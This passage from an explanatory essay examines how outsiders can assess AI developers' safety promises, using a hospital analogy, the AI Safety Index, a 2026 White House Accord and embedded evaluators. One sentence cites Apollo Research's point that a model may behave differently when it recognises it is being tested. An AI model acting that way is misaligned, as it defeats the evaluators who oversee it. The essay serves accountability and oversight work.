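The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models came close to certain dangers. They thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic's overall grade was nevertheless the same in July as in December, before the company removed its promise to pause. The grade averages everything from privacy to whistleblowing, so the unchanged result isn't necessarily a mistake, but the grade is a poor guide to whether a company keeps its word.

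Companies can also lose marks for things they never promised. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Another is whether it answered the institute's survey, which Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. A less concerned panel might have given higher grades. The finding about pause pledges depends much less on the panel's views, because anyone can compare the old and new policies.

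Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open models like its own, which customers can adapt and fit with their own safety controls. This is a fair objection to some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral, which had signed the Seoul pledge, was still being told in July 2026 to publish a full safety framework.

### When silence looks like a breach

All three assessments rely mainly on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Wang and colleagues give a zero both to a company that leaves its model weights unprotected and to one that protects them well but doesn't publish the details, to avoid helping thieves.

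How much a zero reveals depends on how likely a company that complied would be to say so. Suppose an assessor initially thinks a company has an even chance of guarding its weights properly. If only 40 per cent of companies that do so publish the evidence, and none of the others can, then the chance that a silent company is complying is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 0.375.

The company's silence lowers the assessor's probability that it kept the promise only from 50 per cent to about 38. But if the promise were to test models for bias, and 90 per cent of companies that did the tests published them, silence would lower the probability to 9 per cent. Assessors should therefore treat missing evidence as a strong sign of a broken promise when companies have no good reason to keep quiet, and as a weak sign when the promise concerns security.

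Scoring silence as failure gives companies a reason to publish more. Wang and colleagues defend their rule partly on this ground, since companies control their own scores by deciding what to disclose. They found that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security, so companies can evidently disclose something about each. However, the rule also rewards a company that publishes a confident account of controls it rarely uses.

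### How much a clean record proves

An assessor with full access to the hospital's records would still have to decide how many to check. If the true breach rate is p, and breaches are independent of one another, the chance of finding no breaches in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Cases checked, with no breach | Highest breach rate at 95% confidence |
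|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 90 | 3.3% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 0 | 100% |

If an assessor samples 300 proposed refusals at random and finds that a doctor reviewed every one on time, the breach rate is probably below 1 per cent. That is a good result, but at twenty cases a week it still allows for about ten late reviews a year. A hospital where only one review in 10,000 was late would need a clean record of about 30,000 cases to prove it, which would take almost 29 years, well beyond its ten-year promise.

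The sample also has to include the nights when the promise is hard to keep. Three hundred consecutive refusals cover only fifteen weeks, and if those weeks fall in summer, they provide little evidence about a flu winter. If the assessor samples the whole year and 90 of the 300 refusals come from short-staffed nights, finding no breaches puts the breach rate on those nights below 3.3 per cent. An assessor who wants a tighter bound should deliberately sample more short-staffed nights.

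Missing records can matter more than sampling error. If six of the 300 records are missing and the hospital can't explain why, the breach rate in the sample could be anything from zero to 2 per cent. A single recorded breach raises the upper bound only from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. If an assessor penalises one recorded breach more heavily than six missing records, the hospital will have an incentive to lose records.

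If-then commitments produce far fewer cases. Suppose a developer's trigger has been met three times, and the developer added the promised safeguards each time. Its breach rate could still be as high as 63 per cent, because a developer with that rate would have a 5 per cent chance of keeping its promise three times in a row. The assessor has no reason to expect the developer to break its promise most of the time, but three cases can't rule it out, so the assessor's opinion has to rest mostly on other evidence. The three cases may also have been easy ones, in which the safeguards were ready before the model was.

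A commitment whose trigger has never been met has no record of being kept or broken. According to Anthropic, the trigger for its promise to pause had never been met when the company withdrew the promise, so anyone assessing it before then had to rely on other evidence.

People assessing Anthropic's promise to pause could have compared what the company would lose by pausing with what it would lose by breaking the promise. They could also have looked at the rules for changing the policy, which let the company's own board approve a new version. Both the incentives and the rules gave reason to doubt that the promise would hold, although this is easier to see now than it was then.

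A third kind of evidence is a rehearsal. The patients' council could have the software propose refusing a test patient at two in the morning, without warning, and time how long the doctor takes to arrive. A developer could give its staff a mock test result above a threshold and see who orders the model's withdrawal and how quickly. The Future of Life Institute says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment without the executives, and that OpenAI's leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group. A rehearsal would establish who has the authority. It would be weaker evidence of whether they would use it in a real case, because withdrawing a model in a drill loses no revenue.

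### The White House Accord

Outsiders can learn much more if a company lets them in. After California's legislators dropped independent audits from SB 53, the idea reappeared in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The text fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Each company agreed to four layers of checks:

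- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use, and keep them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company deals with them.

The third layer is narrower than it may appear. In the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an outside auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. In the hospital example, an auditor with this brief could approve the lock without asking whether the doctor had opened the patient's notes. Under the accord, the auditor also reports to the board committee, and none of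 the four layers requires anyone to publish the findings.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies have no common auditor or single testing method, though they say they will meet to set standards. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that audits technology companies. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the Accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks.

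Choosing the auditor gives a company another advantage. Suppose one of its controls is faulty, and each auditor has an 80 per cent chance of finding and reporting the fault. A company that hires an auditor at random has a 20 per cent chance of a clean report. If it can sound out three auditors first and hire the most lenient, the chance that at least one would pass the control is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent.

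Desai's firm sells accredited assessments of AI systems, and the minimum qualifications she recommends would probably bring it work. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) is open about a similar interest, arguing that a credible market would protect careful auditors from careless competitors who undercut them. Strict accreditation might even exclude the small research groups that understand the models best, though Desai says technical evaluators and assurance professionals each have something the other lacks. The gaps she identifies are still real, and readers can confirm that the page does not define independence.

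The companies later agreed to hire an auditor by the end of December 2026, but did not settle what the auditor must examine.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Two weeks before the Accord, Dario Amodei had made a more demanding promise, to embed independent evaluators in Anthropic with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

The case for such access is that testing a finished model just before release misses a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst failures may happen earlier, while a company is using a model internally, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, hopes to do this work itself, but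 its argument is still good, because nobody could have learned about the hospital's night reviews by testing the software.

Anthropic moved first, naming the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and paying for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard that Accenture appears not to meet.

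In mid-October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can instead see the evidence and publish their conclusions. This is a sensible way to handle information the company can't disclose, but the public must then trust the evaluator rather than the company, so the evaluator's independence is crucial. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture could meet that test, because it is large enough to survive without Anthropic's business, and still have a strong interest in keeping Anthropic happy as a client.

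OpenAI's start was rougher. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company dismissed three employees that autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was committed to embedding outside assessors. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but evaluators learn a great deal from talking with staff, and will learn less if staff think they could be fired for it.

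On 16 November OpenAI signed its agreements with the evaluators Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised, though he accepts that they plausibly satisfy the Accord. An assessor asked whether OpenAI had "kept its promise on outside evaluation" could therefore honestly answer yes or no, depending on whether they meant the Accord or Altman's promise. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may still provide the fuller access.

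It is too early to know what the evaluators will achieve. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Apollo proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute each of a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. The hospital's auditor could treat "a doctor examines every patient before a refusal" as such a claim. She would compare the bedside terminal's times with the rota, ask the night nurses what usually happens, and phone patients who were sent home. This would be a much harder test than checking that the controls operate as intended.

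### An assessment sheet for the hospital

Suppose the patients' council hires an auditor at the end of the sixth year to assess the rewritten promise. The sheet below sets out what she might do and find.

| Question | What the auditor does | What she finds | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it clear enough to check? | Has two outsiders judge the same 50 past cases separately | They agree on 48; both disputes concern patients told to come back in the morning | Yes, with one gap to close |
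| Has the hospital kept it? | Samples 300 proposed refusals from the whole year | Two late reviews and three missing records | Mostly; breaches are probably below 2 per cent, or 3.5 if the missing records hide breaches |
| Will it last? | Compares the cost of complying with the cost of a breach, reads the amendment clause, and looks for hard cases | The hospital kept its promise through its one flu winter; the council can block changes; the new director wants to cut the second night doctor | Uncertain |
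| Does it do any good? | Follows up patients whom doctors admitted against the software's proposal | Doctors overruled 90 of 1,040 proposals, and 28 of those patients needed a bed | Yes, though in the first year the figure was 60 |

The third row contains the weakest evidence. The hospital kept its commitment through a single flu winter, but the breach rate in such winters could still be as high as 95 per cent, so the auditor relies mainly on the council's power to block changes. She would be more confident if the hospital had rehearsed a night with only one doctor.

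The last row shows that the promise can lose value even if compliance stays the same. If the software keeps improving, doctors will find fewer mistakes to correct, and the council may want to prepare for the argument of the eighth year. However, the count of 28 patients measures only one kind of benefit and leaves out what a person's judgement is worth to patients who would have gone home either way.

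Combining the four answers into one grade would be a mistake. A promise that is clear, kept and likely to last but useless would score three out of four, higher than an unclear promise that saves 28 people a year but may not last. The AI Safety Index has a similar problem. Anthropic's C+ combines a B+ for sharing information with a D+ for its preparations against existential risk, even though being open about a danger does not make up for being unprepared for it.

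### Promises that people manage to the measure

Once the hospital's managers know what the auditor counts, they can improve the count without improving the care. A measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target, a problem often called Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart.

England's health service set a target for emergency departments to deal with nearly all patients within four hours. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes patients waiting in queues of ambulances outside hospitals until staff were confident of meeting the target, because the clock started only when patients came in.

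Every row of the sheet can be gamed in a similar way. The hospital could make its promise clearer by removing the parts that are hard to judge, which are often the parts that protect people. It could meet the time limit with two-minute reviews. If the council rewarded doctors for overruling the software, they would soon overrule it more often, filling beds that other patients needed.

AI developers have the same opportunity. The Future of Life Institute tells each company how to raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of its suggestions, such as restoring a promise to pause, would require much more than that. Others, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy, require little and may change little. The institute says that Meta's whistleblowing policy scores reasonably well but that the company undermines it by enforcing an agreement that stops a critic from speaking.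 It also accepts that its method may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to document. But the institute wants its grades to put pressure on companies, and grades that no company could improve would not do that.

Assessors can make gaming harder by pairing measures that are difficult to satisfy together. If there are fewer late reviews but more very short ones, the managers have probably told doctors to hurry. The auditor can also keep secret which nights she will check, while leaving the promise itself public so that the hospital knows exactly what it owes patients. She can choose the nights after they have passed, when nobody can add a doctor to the rota. She should still telephone some of the patients, because they know whether anyone examined them.
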